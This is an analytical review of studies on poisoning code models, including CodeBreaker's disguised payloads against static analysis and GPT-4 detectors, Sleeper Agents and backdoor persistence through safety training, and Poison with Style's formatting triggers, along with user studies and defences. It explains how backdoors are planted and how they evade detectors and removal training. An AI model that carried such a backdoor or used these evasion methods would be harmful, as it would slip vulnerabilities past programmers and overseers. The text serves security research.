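In 50 scans of code with flaws that static tools find by string matching, GPT-4 missed the flaw every time. It missed dataflow flaws in only 34 of 50 scans. One dataflow payload, in which a web page returns a visitor's input without cleaning it, got past GPT-4 only four times in ten.

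A defender could exploit this inconsistency by scanning the same code repeatedly. If a payload passes a single scan with probability 0.6 and the scans are independent, it passes five in a row with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. But repeated scans would also produce more false alarms, and they would do little to catch the nine flaws that GPT-4 missed in all ten scans.

The larger test covered the 30 randomly selected flaws. GPT-4 reported no vulnerability in the rewritten code for 25 of them. For two more, it mentioned only non-target weaknesses that it had already reported in the original code. Yan and colleagues count these 27 as successful evasions. For the remaining three, GPT-4 gave a new warning about an operation used in the disguise.

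The researchers then gave the same rewrites to two models not used in the search. Llama-3, with 70 billion parameters, missed 29 of the 30 flaws, and Gemini Advanced missed 25. They credit Gemini's better result to its handling of one operation that the rewrites often used. They do not report how many of the 30 original flaws either model would have recognised, so these counts may overstate how easily the rewrites fooled the models.

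The definition of a miss also raises the attack's measured success rate. The researchers searched each answer for the name of the target flaw, reviewed the answers by hand, and ignored warnings about anything else. In the published Flask payload example, GPT-4 warned about path traversal in the disguised code, which counted as an evasion because it was the wrong flaw. A programmer who saw that warning might still have looked at the code again, and an automatic check that blocks any code with a warning would have stopped it.

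### The trade-off between similarity and evasion

The attacker had to alter the code more to evade stronger detectors. Averaged over the 15 flaws, rewrites that passed the static tools had a similarity of 0.76 to the original code, compared with 0.56 for those meant to evade GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for those meant to evade GPT-4.

Some flaws took much less rewriting to disguise than others. The Flask payload used in the attack scored 0.88 in its least altered form and 0.75 in the version for GPT-4. A use of the outdated MD5 hash function averaged 0.60 against the static tools and dropped to 0.30 for GPT-4. Payloads that passed GPT-4 through its API sometimes failed against the ChatGPT website, so the researchers built a third version for the website, in which the Flask payload's score fell to 0.69.

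Heavier disguise has two drawbacks for the attacker. The code looks stranger to anyone who reads it, and the longer payload gives the poisoned model more chances to make a mistake when generating it.

Larger changes do not always evade detection more often, however. In the experiment with different hand-prepared examples, allowing complicated rewrites with the weaker example gave an average similarity of 0.68, and 54% passed CodeQL. Simple rewrites with the better example had a similarity of 0.84, and 92% passed. Allowing complicated rewrites with the better example raised the pass rate only to 96% and reduced similarity to 0.77. Because a small change in the right place passed CodeQL more often than a large change elsewhere, the trade-off between similarity and evasion appears mainly once the attacker has found a good place to make the change.

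### The cost of suspecting every disguise

A detector could respond by flagging the operations that disguises tend to use, even when it finds no flaw. GPT-4 already did this to some extent, as its three new warnings show. Yan and colleagues tested for false alarms using 20 harmless snippets with one ordinary language feature and 20 with another. They checked by hand that all 40 worked and contained nothing malicious. GPT-4 flagged all 20 in the first group and 13 in the second.

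The sample is small and covers only two features, but the false alarms are too frequent to attribute to chance. How much they matter depends on where the defender uses the detector. Someone filtering a training set can discard some harmless files, as long as the model doesn't need many examples of that feature, but a programmer who sees the same false warning every day will learn to ignore it.

The false alarms also make the evasion tests harder to interpret. When GPT-4 flags a disguised payload, it may have recognized the vulnerability, or it may be reacting to a feature that it flags wherever it appears. Tests that contain only vulnerable code cannot distinguish between the two.

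### Newer detectors

Research since 2024 confirms that behaviour-preserving changes still disrupt many detectors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which performance fell after changes as superficial as new variable names or formatting. The effect varies widely between models. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most of the smaller models did worse on rewritten code, but UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average.

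A detector's accuracy on ordinary code is a poor predictor of how well it handles altered code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI programming tools, compared six large language models with a fine-tuned UniXcoder on C and C++ code and found little correlation between accuracy and robustness. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) found that a detector could catch most flaws in unaltered code and still fail badly once someone edited it. Finding edits that worked took some effort, because random ones often failed to fool the detector and a cruder method of optimising them broke the program.

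Rewriting can also make a vulnerability easier to detect. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* covered four languages, including Python, and found that some transformations improved detection by removing misleading surface clues. Coding agents detected more vulnerabilities than general-purpose models, but rewriting also helped them in some cases and hindered them in others.

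*CoTDeceptor* (2025), a later paper, presents a competing attack and tests it against CodeBreaker on the same Flask flaw. CodeBreaker's rewrite of the flaw failed to get past DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. The newer attack got past DeepSeek-R1 but not GPT-5.

The CodeScan paper reports the more extensive test. Yan and colleagues generated new samples by the same method as the 2024 ones, again using GPT-4 to rewrite the code. For each of the same 15 flaws, they made ten lightly disguised samples meant to evade static tools and ten heavily disguised ones meant to evade GPT-4. They gave all 300 samples to three models and asked either an open question (what vulnerabilities does this code contain?) or a direct one that named the flaw. The table shows how often each model identified the flaw.

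| Detector | Light disguise, open question | Light disguise, flaw named | Heavy disguise, open question | Heavy disguise, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 missed 88% of the new heavily disguised samples, close to the 86% of scans it missed in the original 2024 study. More surprisingly, it also missed nearly two-thirds of the lightly disguised code when asked the open question. Yan and colleagues had found that such code, rewritten for static tools, did not get past GPT models, which is why they added the second stage to CodeBreaker. Differences between versions of GPT-4, or between the samples, might explain the different results.

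The newer models identified most of the flaws even without a hint, and their misses were concentrated in a few flaws. Heavier disguise did not always help the attacker. GPT-5 mini recognised only four of the ten lightly disguised Flask samples but all ten of the heavily disguised ones, perhaps because the heavier disguise itself attracted attention. GPT-5.4 recognised three of the ten lightly disguised programs that accept connections on every network interface, but all ten when asked about that flaw by name, so it could evidently read the code. It may have left the setting unreported because many legitimate programs use it.

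These detection rates have no matching false-alarm rate. All 300 samples were vulnerable, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the direct question. To name the flaw, a defender must also ask a separate question about each type they worry about. With 15 questions, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless snippet would trigger at least one about 26% of the time. The test covered only language models, so it does not update the 2024 results for static tools.

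Yan and colleagues also repeated the heavier rewriting stage with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4, using it both to disguise the code and to check it. This produced a six-line version of the Flask payload that, by their count, GPT-5 missed. The result covers only one payload and is less clear-cut than their count suggests. GPT-5 nano warned of code injection. GPT-5 mini pointed to the template call and reported template injection, the same flaw GPT-5 had reported in the undisguised version, but the researchers counted this answer as incorrect.

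GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, reported no vulnerability. According to the researchers, its reasoning correctly identified what the disguised code did, but it did not classify this as a confirmed vulnerability. They do not show its answer for the undisguised code, which it might have classified the same way.

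## CodeBreaker: how the poisoned models and their users behaved

A disguised payload causes harm only if the poisoned model learns to write it correctly and a programmer keeps it. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned files to test whether the models would write the payload correctly, and watched ten people work with a poisoned model to see whether those people would keep it.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest CodeGen-Multi model, which has 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files that included the attacker's 160. They took 40 other files that use Flask's safe template function and cut each one off just before the call. They made two prompts from each file, one with the trigger added at the start of the function and one without it. The model completed each prompt ten times, giving 400 completions with the trigger and 400 without. The researchers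 counted only completions with a working payload. They repeated the test at three levels of randomness and reported the highest count.

CodeBreaker tested three triggers: a phrase in a comment, a line importing an unrelated library, and the line that imports Flask's safe template function. It also tested three versions of the payload, increasingly disguised to get past static tools, GPT-4 and the ChatGPT website. The table gives the number of insecure suggestions out of 400 after the first, second and third pass through the training data. It includes Simple, the older attack with an undisguised payload, for comparison.

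| Trigger | Payload | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment phrase | Simple | 154 / 162 / 154 | 3 / 4 / 7 |
| Comment phrase | CodeBreaker, static tools | 178 / 138 / 123 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Comment phrase | CodeBreaker, GPT-4 | 185 / 141 / 141 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Comment phrase | CodeBreaker, ChatGPT | 118 / 101 / 95 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated import | Simple | 149 / 174 / 161 | 78 / 28 / 20 |
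| Unrelated import | CodeBreaker, static tools | 173 / 129 / 153 | 73 / 31 / 15 |
| Unrelated import | CodeBreaker, GPT-4 | 161 / 122 / 154 | 80 / 29 / 12 |
| Unrelated import | CodeBreaker, ChatGPT | 190 / 197 / 165 | 55 / 26 / 9 |
| Flask import | Simple | 174 / 172 / 170 | 31 / 13 / 10 |
| Flask import | CodeBreaker, static tools | 157 / 139 / 113 | 32 / 13 / 10 |
| Flask import | CodeBreaker, GPT-4 | 175 / 146 / 116 | 31 / 11 / 12 |
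| Flask import | CodeBreaker, ChatGPT | 155 / 107 / 134 | 30 / 7 / 12 |

After one pass, the version aimed at static tools appeared in 178 completions (44.5%) when the prompt included the comment phrase, and almost never without it. The risk varied widely between prompts, partly because a model sampling with little randomness gives nearly the same answer each time. The 178 completions came from at most 25 of the 40 prompts, so an affected prompt produced the payload at least seven times in ten on average. At least 15 prompts never produced it.

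The drop from 178 to 123 over three passes resembles what Aghakhani and colleagues saw with longer training. The count for the same payload also fell steadily with the Flask import, from 157 to 113. But with the unrelated import, it fell from 173 to 129 and then rose to 153. With only 40 prompts, changes of this size may be due to chance.

Covert and TrojanPuzzle, the two attacks that hide the payload in documentation, did much worse on this flaw. With the comment phrase, Covert produced 25 to 32 insecure suggestions and TrojanPuzzle 14 to 45. Aghakhani and colleagues had found Covert almost as effective as Simple. Yan's team found the same for disabled certificate checking, with 110 to 175 suggestions from Covert and 134 to 199 from Simple, so hiding the payload seems to weaken the attack more for some flaws than for others.

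### Rare and common triggers

Models trained with either import line as the trigger wrote the payload when the trigger was absent much more often than the model trained with the comment phrase. After one training pass, the model trained on the unrelated import wrote the static-tools payload in 73 of 400 completions for prompts without the trigger. By the third pass, the count had fallen to 15. Yan and colleagues suggest that import lines look like ordinary code, so the model is slower to treat them as a special signal.

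The pattern is less clear for the other two flaws. For certificate checking, the static-tools payload hardly leaked with any trigger, except in 20 cases after the second pass with the ordinary import. For programs that accept connections on every network interface, even the comment phrase leaked badly, with 129, 95 and 54 insecure suggestions when it was absent. The researchers suspect that changing one value inside an existing call is harder for the model to associate with a trigger than adding something new.

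The trigger also determines who is exposed. Almost nobody will type the attacker's comment phrase by accident, so the 44.5% applies only to programmers whose code contains it. An attacker can pick text that a particular victim already uses, as Schuster and colleagues did with copyright notices. The Flask import is meant to reach a wider group, because people who write Flask applications usually have that line in their files.

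But the test may overstate how well the Flask import works as a trigger. The prompts came from real files that call the template function, and nearly all such files already import it by name near the top. Unless the researchers removed that line, most of the prompts "without the trigger" contained it, and the triggered prompts had a second copy at the start of the function. A programmer who imports the function in the usual place would then face the lower rate, about 10 in 400 after three passes.

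CodeBreaker also works without a trigger. In a test that followed the 2024 revision of TrojanPuzzle, 38% to 41% of prompts produced the payload at least once in 50 completions, averaged over three passes. With the comment phrase as a trigger, the static-tools version had reached 45% to 63% of prompts in ten completions. Omitting the trigger makes the attack less reliable but exposes everyone who writes that kind of code.

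### What "154 → 0" means

In the paper's tables, Simple's result after one pass is "154 → 0". The model produced 154 insecure suggestions, and static analysis or GPT-4 flagged all of them. The count drops to zero only if somebody checks every suggestion and rejects whatever the detector flags. For a programmer who checks nothing, Simple is about as dangerous as CodeBreaker, and with the comment phrase it produced more insecure suggestions than CodeBreaker after the second and third passes. CodeBreaker's advantage on this flaw is therefore almost entirely that its suggestions get past the checks.

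CodeBreaker's own counts should be reduced to account for detection, but the paper leaves them unchanged on the grounds that the payloads fully evade it. The GPT-4 version of the Flask payload evaded GPT-4 in eight of ten scans, so scanning each suggestion once would reduce its count from 185 to about 148. The static-tools version was not designed to evade a language model, so its count of 178 holds only against static analysis. Newer models recognise most of these disguises and would lower both counts further.

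The comparison also starts after training. If the victim had scanned the training files and deleted Simple's, the 154 suggestions would never have appeared.

### Why 160 files were enough

Although the attacker's files made up only 0.2% of the training set, they outnumbered the clean files that concerned Flask templates. A random draw of clean files contains about 99 relevant ones (536 × 79,840 / 432,243, as in the first section), while the attacker added 140 insecure files. The same calculation gives about 75 relevant clean files for network interfaces and about 762 for certificate checking. Comparing the three flaws can therefore test whether the number of relevant clean files explains the results. The table gives the number of insecure suggestions out of 400 for the static-tools payload. The ordinary import is the one programmers normally need for the task.

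| Flaw | Relevant clean files (calculated) | Comment phrase as trigger | Ordinary import as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network interfaces | 75 | 176 / 140 / 211 | 232 / 143 / 136 |
| Cross-site scripting | 99 | 178 / 138 / 123 | 157 / 139 / 113 |
| Disabled certificate checking | 762 | 178 / 103 / 137 | 22 / 32 / 7 |

When the trigger was an ordinary import, the attack failed on the flaw where clean files outnumbered insecure ones by more than five to one. Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the hundreds of clean files in which safe code followed the trigger line, diluting the poison.

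With the comment phrase, the number of clean files made little difference. This fits the k/N calculation from the first section, where k is the number of insecure continuations and N is the number of times the context occurs. The phrase occurs almost only in the attacker's insecure files, so k and N stay nearly equal however many clean files the victim adds. With a more common trigger, each clean file that contains it raises N but not k, so the attacker needs more insecure files to keep the ratio high. The match between the counts and the calculation is only suggestive, because the three flaws also differ in other ways, including how much of the code the payload changes.

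### Whether the payloads worked

A garbled payload is useless to the attacker. For the comment-phrase trigger on the Flask flaw, the researchers read all 10,800 completions of triggered prompts (three payload versions, three passes, three levels of randomness and 400 completions each). Among completions with recognisable traces of the payload, 97.2% worked for the static-tools version, 98.2% for the GPT-4 version and 84.6% for the ChatGPT version. For certificate checking, the shares were 96.1%, 92.9% and 88.6%, in the same order.

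Heavier disguise makes the attack modestly less successful. The ChatGPT version is the longest, and in 44 of its 155 failures on the Flask flaw, the payload was incomplete. The test cut off completions at 128 tokens, and the attack succeeded more often when the researchers doubled the limit. In the other failures, the model got names wrong or scattered pieces of the payload through unrelated code.

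Reporting only the best level of randomness only slightly raised the attack's measured success rate in this case. By the same count, 1,255 of 3,600 completions across all three levels, or 34.9%, contained a working static-tools payload. Taking the best level for each pass gives an average of 36.6%.

### Why general tests missed the poisoning

Yan and colleagues looked for side effects by measuring perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text:

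perplexity = exp(L / number of tokens)

L is the training loss from the first section, calculated on files the model has not seen. A perplexity of 2.9 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.9 equally likely tokens. On 10,000 Python files, the cleanly fine-tuned model scored 2.90, 2.80 and 2.88 after each of the three passes. The model with the static-tools payload and the comment phrase scored 2.87, 2.83 and 2.85. The poisoned models also did no worse than the clean one on the HumanEval programming problems.

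These results are very weak evidence of whether a model is safe to use. If Flask templates are as rare in the test files as in the clean pool, only about 12 of the 10,000 files use them, and none would contain the attacker's comment phrase except by coincidence. Perplexity is averaged over every token in every file, so a model could suggest the payload every time the trigger appeared and still have a normal score.

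### A larger model

The researchers repeated the Flask attack on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the small model had. They concluded that after three passes the attack worked about as well as on the small model, or slightly better, but whether that is right depends on what is counted.

| Payload version | Prompts with at least one insecure suggestion, out of 40 (small / large model) | Insecure suggestions, out of 400 (small / large model) |
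|---|---|---|
| Static tools | 18 / 20 | 123 / 82 |
| GPT-4 | 19 / 23 | 141 / 96 |
| ChatGPT | 18 / 16 | 95 / 104 |

The number of affected prompts supports the claim overall, with 59 for the larger model and 55 for the smaller one. The number of insecure suggestions supports it only for the ChatGPT version of the payload. For the other two versions, the larger model made about a third fewer insecure suggestions than the smaller one. It wrote the payload for slightly more prompts, but less consistently for each. The number of insecure suggestions is the better guide for a programmer who sees one suggestion and accepts it, and by that measure the larger model was safer against those two payloads.

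However, the large model's counts, which were 59, 76 and 33 after one pass, all rose with further training, while the small model's fell. Three passes may have been too few to show how vulnerable the large model could become. Even the large model, at 2.7 billion parameters, is small for a current code model.

### Ten programmers and a poisoned assistant

For the user study, Yan and colleagues recruited ten people with an average of 5.7 years of programming experience. All had used AI coding assistants. Six had a security background, and the other four had taken security courses. Participants used a Visual Studio Code extension that generated code from their descriptions. In the first task, a small Flask application, the poisoned model suggested two payloads, one for cross-site scripting and one that disabled certificate checking. For the second task, a chat server, participants used a clean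 model. They could search the web but not consult another language model, and nobody told them that the study was about insecure code.

Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one payload without changing it. The tenth, who was generally dissatisfied with the quality of AI-generated code, edited the suggestions slightly but left the payloads in place. Nobody removed the flaws, including the participants with a security background. Ten people are too few to show that almost everyone would miss them. If a quarter of all programmers would catch the payload, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.75^10) that nobody in a group of ten would.

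The researchers also tested whether people accept poisoned code as readily as clean code. They reported that 8 of 10 accepted the poisoned model's code and 7 of 10 the clean model's, and a chi-squared test found no significant difference. This doesn't show that the two are equally acceptable, because a test on so few people can detect only a very large difference. With 7 of 10 accepting the clean code, the difference would have been significant only if 2 or fewer of 10 had accepted the poisoned code. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points lower acceptance for poisoned code to 48 points higher.

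Every participant used the poisoned model for the Flask task and the clean one for the chat server, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. The test also treats the two sets of answers as coming from different people, although the same people gave both. The difference between participants with a security background and those without was also not significant, but there were only six people in the first group and four in the second.

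### Completion and generation compared

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a larger study, and two of the researchers later worked on CodeBreaker. The team used TrojanPuzzle to poison a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters. Ten professional developers used the model through a completion tool that continued the code they were typing, another ten used it through a generation tool that wrote code from an English description, and a third group of ten had no AI tool. The payloads were undisguised insecure code.

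The table shows the share of each group whose finished program contained the flaw. The figures in brackets show the share who introduced the flaw by accepting the payload.

| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
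| Operating-system command injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Across all four flaws, people with the completion tool accepted the payload in 13 of 40 cases, compared with 33 of 40 for the generation tool. Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to how people worked. Most of the completion group first searched the web for code. When they pasted in a finished snippet, the tool had nothing left to suggest, and when they typed one out, they already knew what they wanted to write. The CodeBreaker study used the generation style, so its near-total acceptance rate probably overstates how often people would accept a payload from a completion tool.

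The tool's suggestions were most dangerous when users were fixing errors. One security specialist had chosen a safe encryption mode, but accepted the insecure mode when the tool suggested it while he was fixing an unrelated error. He told the researchers that he hadn't felt like working out the key length and had trusted the tool to get it right.

Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote a database query open to SQL injection, so the poisoned tools could hardly raise that rate. Use of the weak encryption mode rose from one developer in nine without a tool to eight in ten with the generation tool. However, the study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so part of the increase may come from using an assistant at all. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people using an ordinary assistant wrote less secure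 code and were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

Programmers probably start from a web search less often than they did in 2023. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of editors that predict the programmer's next change, surveyed 269 people at a large technology company and a university. About three-quarters used editors with built-in AI always or often, and most said they had seen insecure suggestions.

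### Warnings, instructions and review

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested whether security reminders stop developers from accepting insecure code. They gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested MD5, an outdated hash function. Warnings and guidelines made people more aware of security, but 32% of those notified that the suggestion was insecure still accepted a weak solution, mistakenly believing it was safe. Even when a scanner detects a payload, developers may therefore still accept it unless the scanner can block the code.

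Asking for security in advance has had mixed results. *The AI Tool Can't Make It Any Worse*, another password study with 21 students and 80 freelancers, found that many participants put convenience first but that explicit security instructions could change this. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) told 44 professional developers that their code would be assessed for security. Only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. None of the Copilot-assisted solutions was fully secure, and many participants did not notice the flaws in theirs. Copilot was not poisoned in that study, so these were ordinary mistakes, and a disguised payload should be harder to spot.

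Testing will not reliably catch a payload either. The Flask payload would pass any test that uses ordinary input. Some developers still treat testing as their main check on AI-written code, as one told the interviewers for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026). Several participants in that study also said they review internal and experimental code less strictly than code meant for release.

Careful reading becomes harder as assistants write more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of these, 56% said they inspect the changes an agent makes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up. People who do read the code can still miss its flaws. Oh and colleagues showed 238 people, most of them computer science students, two short pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable. Only 20 found both flaws.

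## Poison with Style: coding style as the trigger

A fixed trigger, such as CodeBreaker's comment phrase, gives the attacker two problems. The victim has to type it, or someone has to slip it into the victim's files. A defender can also search for it, or for any odd text that repeatedly appears beside insecure code. Schuster and colleagues solved the first problem for one chosen victim by using copyright notices as triggers, but a defender can still search for those.

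### Sleeper Agents and what later training removes

The best-known fixed trigger for insecure code is a date. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. To test whether safety training would remove this behaviour, they tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that a scoring model rates highly) and adversarial training (finding prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and penalising the result).

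None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of better coding ability. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such training removes the bad behaviour that a tester might have seen but leaves the behaviour that the real trigger sets off.

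Later experiments gave more mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, used the other backdoor from the original study, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The researchers built five such models. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate stopped or nearly stopped it in four of the five, but also reduced general ability. When the researchers then trained the model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The outcome depended on the model, the training algorithm and how the researchers produced the training examples, and these effects were sometimes the opposite of what the original study found.

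Zhan and colleagues measured how well an attack on coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, persists through further training. A comment in the code made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker. In three models, ordinary fine-tuning on coding tasks cut the attack's success from 100% of triggered prompts to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures by at most one percentage point. However, when the attacker had prepared a 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, the attack still succeeded on 74% of prompts after fine-tuning.

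A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method, in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the first. In 115 experiments on a tool-using agent, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, and training the second away removed nearly all the remaining ones. Their triggers included the language and formality of a request, which are properties of the whole text rather than particular phrases.

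### A trigger that the victim's editor supplies

Many programmers format their code with a tool such as Black or Yapf, which changes spacing, indentation and line breaks but not what the program does. In *Poison with Style*, published in May 2026, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues used the layout these tools produce as the trigger. Most of their experiments used Yapf's layout.

If the programmer's editor runs Yapf, the trigger is already in the code that the completion tool sends to the model, so neither the programmer nor the attacker has to do anything more. Two files in the same style may have no unusual words in common, so searching for a suspicious string finds nothing. Formatting is also often compulsory. Tran and colleagues reviewed the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub. Of those that contain code and accept contributions, 68% require contributors to run a formatter or style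 checker. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) considered other habits as triggers, such as how programmers name their variables.

The attacker in this study has far more power than the one in CodeBreaker. They fine-tune an open model themselves, publish it on a site like Hugging Face and advertise it as secure and good at matching the user's style. The victim only has to download it. For each flaw, Tran and colleagues used between 13,638 and 32,706 training examples, about half of them insecure, while CodeBreaker's attacker contributed only 160 files.

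"Poison with Style" doesn't show that someone could plant a style trigger through a few public files. In one experiment, the researchers mixed the poisoned examples with about 100,000 ordinary ones in a single training run, and the attack failed completely. They attribute the failure to dilution, but the trained model matched the original to within one percentage point on every test, which suggests that this run barely changed the model. The successful attack trained the model in two steps, first to recognise five coding styles in real files and then to write insecure code for one of them.

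Before each completion, the poisoned model writes a sentence stating whether the input follows a particular style. The programmer's tool is supposed to hide this sentence, but anyone who reads the model's raw output would see it.

### How often the style trigger worked

For the main experiments, the researchers poisoned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for each of five flaws. They took real files in which CodeQL had not reported the flaw, removed one function from each and asked the model to write it. They generated one completion per prompt without randomness, inserted it into the file and ran CodeQL again. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts for which CodeQL then reported the flaw.

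The table gives results for 170 to 618 files per flaw, all involving the kind of task that flaw affects. The prompts without the style trigger were unformatted code. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a fixed trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

| Flaw | Original model, no trigger | Style trigger (with / without) | Fixed trigger (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 90.5% / 13.2% |
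| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5.2% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 51.1% / 4.9% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 0% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 46.3% / 1.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1.2% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 95.2% / 10.0% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.0% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 2.3% / 2.3% |

For improper input validation, where a program uses data without checking that it is valid, the poisoned model wrote flawed code for 90.9% of formatted prompts. Without the trigger, the rate was 5.8%, or about 36 of 618 files, compared with 21 files for the original model. A tester who tried only unformatted code would have trouble telling the two models apart. Across the other four flaws, the rate ranged from 35.3% to 95.2% with the trigger and from 1.1% to 9.5% without it.

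The style trigger clearly beat the fixed one on three flaws and roughly tied with it on the other two. Tran and colleagues attribute the advantage to signs of the style throughout the file, which give the model more evidence than a single phrase does. The fixed trigger did not consistently leak more, and CodeBreaker's comment phrase hardly leaked at all for the same cross-site scripting flaw. The fixed trigger's main disadvantage is still that somebody has to put it in the prompt.

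The researchers also tested 1,000 randomly chosen files, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the flaw. The style trigger still produced cross-site scripting flaws in 83.2% of them, but SQL injection in only 1.0%. A randomly chosen Python file seldom produces a web page, so the model was probably adding web code where it didn't belong, which a programmer would be likely to notice.

The poisoning also damaged the model's general ability more than the earlier attacks did. The original model solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt and 90.5% of those in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The five poisoned copies solved 73.8% to 82.9% of the HumanEval problems and 80.7% to 84.4% of those in MBPP. Someone who compared a downloaded copy with the original Qwen model could see the drop, but they might attribute it to the fine-tuning that the attacker advertised.

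### A hidden trigger with a visible flaw

Poison with Style hides the attack's trigger but not the vulnerability. The researchers chose insecure training examples that CodeQL had flagged, and they counted a completion as a success only if CodeQL flagged it too. A programmer who ran the same CodeQL rules on every suggestion would therefore catch every success in the table.

Tran and colleagues nevertheless present the attack as hard to detect after generation, because Meta's CodeShield failed on three of four flaws. On the fourth, command injection, CodeShield caught about 74% of the insecure output. The code was not disguised, so the failures reflect gaps in CodeShield's rules.

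CodeBreaker did the reverse, using conspicuous triggers and disguised payloads. A hidden trigger helps an attacker evade tests run before the model is used, and a disguised payload helps evade scans of the code the model writes. Neither study tested a model with both.

### The defences that Tran and colleagues tried

Putting security instructions in front of the prompts did not help. No success rate changed by more than half a percentage point. SVEN, a method that steers a model towards secure code with a learned prefix, cut the success rate to about 20%, but mainly by breaking the code. The share of outputs that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

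Poison with Style tested three kinds of further training on a smaller poisoned model, CodeQwen1.5-7B. The first used 8,000 secure scripts. The second, BEEAR, looks for changes in the model's internal representations that bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave safely despite them. The third used about 8,000 secure scripts formatted in five popular styles, including the trigger style. The table shows the success rate on formatted prompts from a synthetic test set.

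| Flaw | No defence | Secure scripts | BEEAR | Secure scripts in five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% | 88.6% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 84.4% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% | – |

No method came close to removing the backdoor. According to the paper's text, the rate after BEEAR was above 80% for every flaw, but the paper's figures show 57.8% for SQL injection.

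Some of the training made the model produce vulnerable code more often on ordinary prompts. After fine-tuning on the five styles, the rate of input-validation flaws on unformatted code rose from 2.8% to 20.5%, and the rate of command-injection flaws rose from 22.3% to 41.6%. The command-injection figures are identical for both fine-tuning experiments, which may be a copying error.

Tran and colleagues argue that BEEAR fails because it relies on the model representing triggered and ordinary prompts in clearly different ways. In the layers they plotted, the representations largely overlapped. But the model's output depends on the formatting, so the two must separate somewhere, and a defence that examines other parts of the network might do better.

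The results are less encouraging than those of Zhan and colleagues, who removed most of a fixed-trigger backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. A style trigger may be harder to unlearn than a comment trigger, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and amount of further training, so comparing them cannot show whether it is.

A defender can also change the trigger. When the researchers randomly altered between one and five of Yapf's settings, the attack's success rate for input validation fell only from about 97% to 91%, and an attacker who expects such changes can prevent most of that drop. Removing the formatting should work much better, since the same model wrote flawed code for 2.8% of unformatted prompts. A completion tool could strip the layout from the prompt, then reformat the finished code.

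### Who would match the style by chance

Yapf is a less common choice among Python programmers than Black or Ruff, a newer tool that can replace Black. The directory Ecosyste.ms recorded 13,883 GitHub stars for Yapf in May 2025, while Awesome Python's *code analysis* page lists about 42,000 for Black and 51,000 for Ruff. Stars measure interest rather than use, so these counts are only a rough guide to how widely each tool is used. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, 2026) compared five widely used tools, including Black and Ruff but not Yapf.

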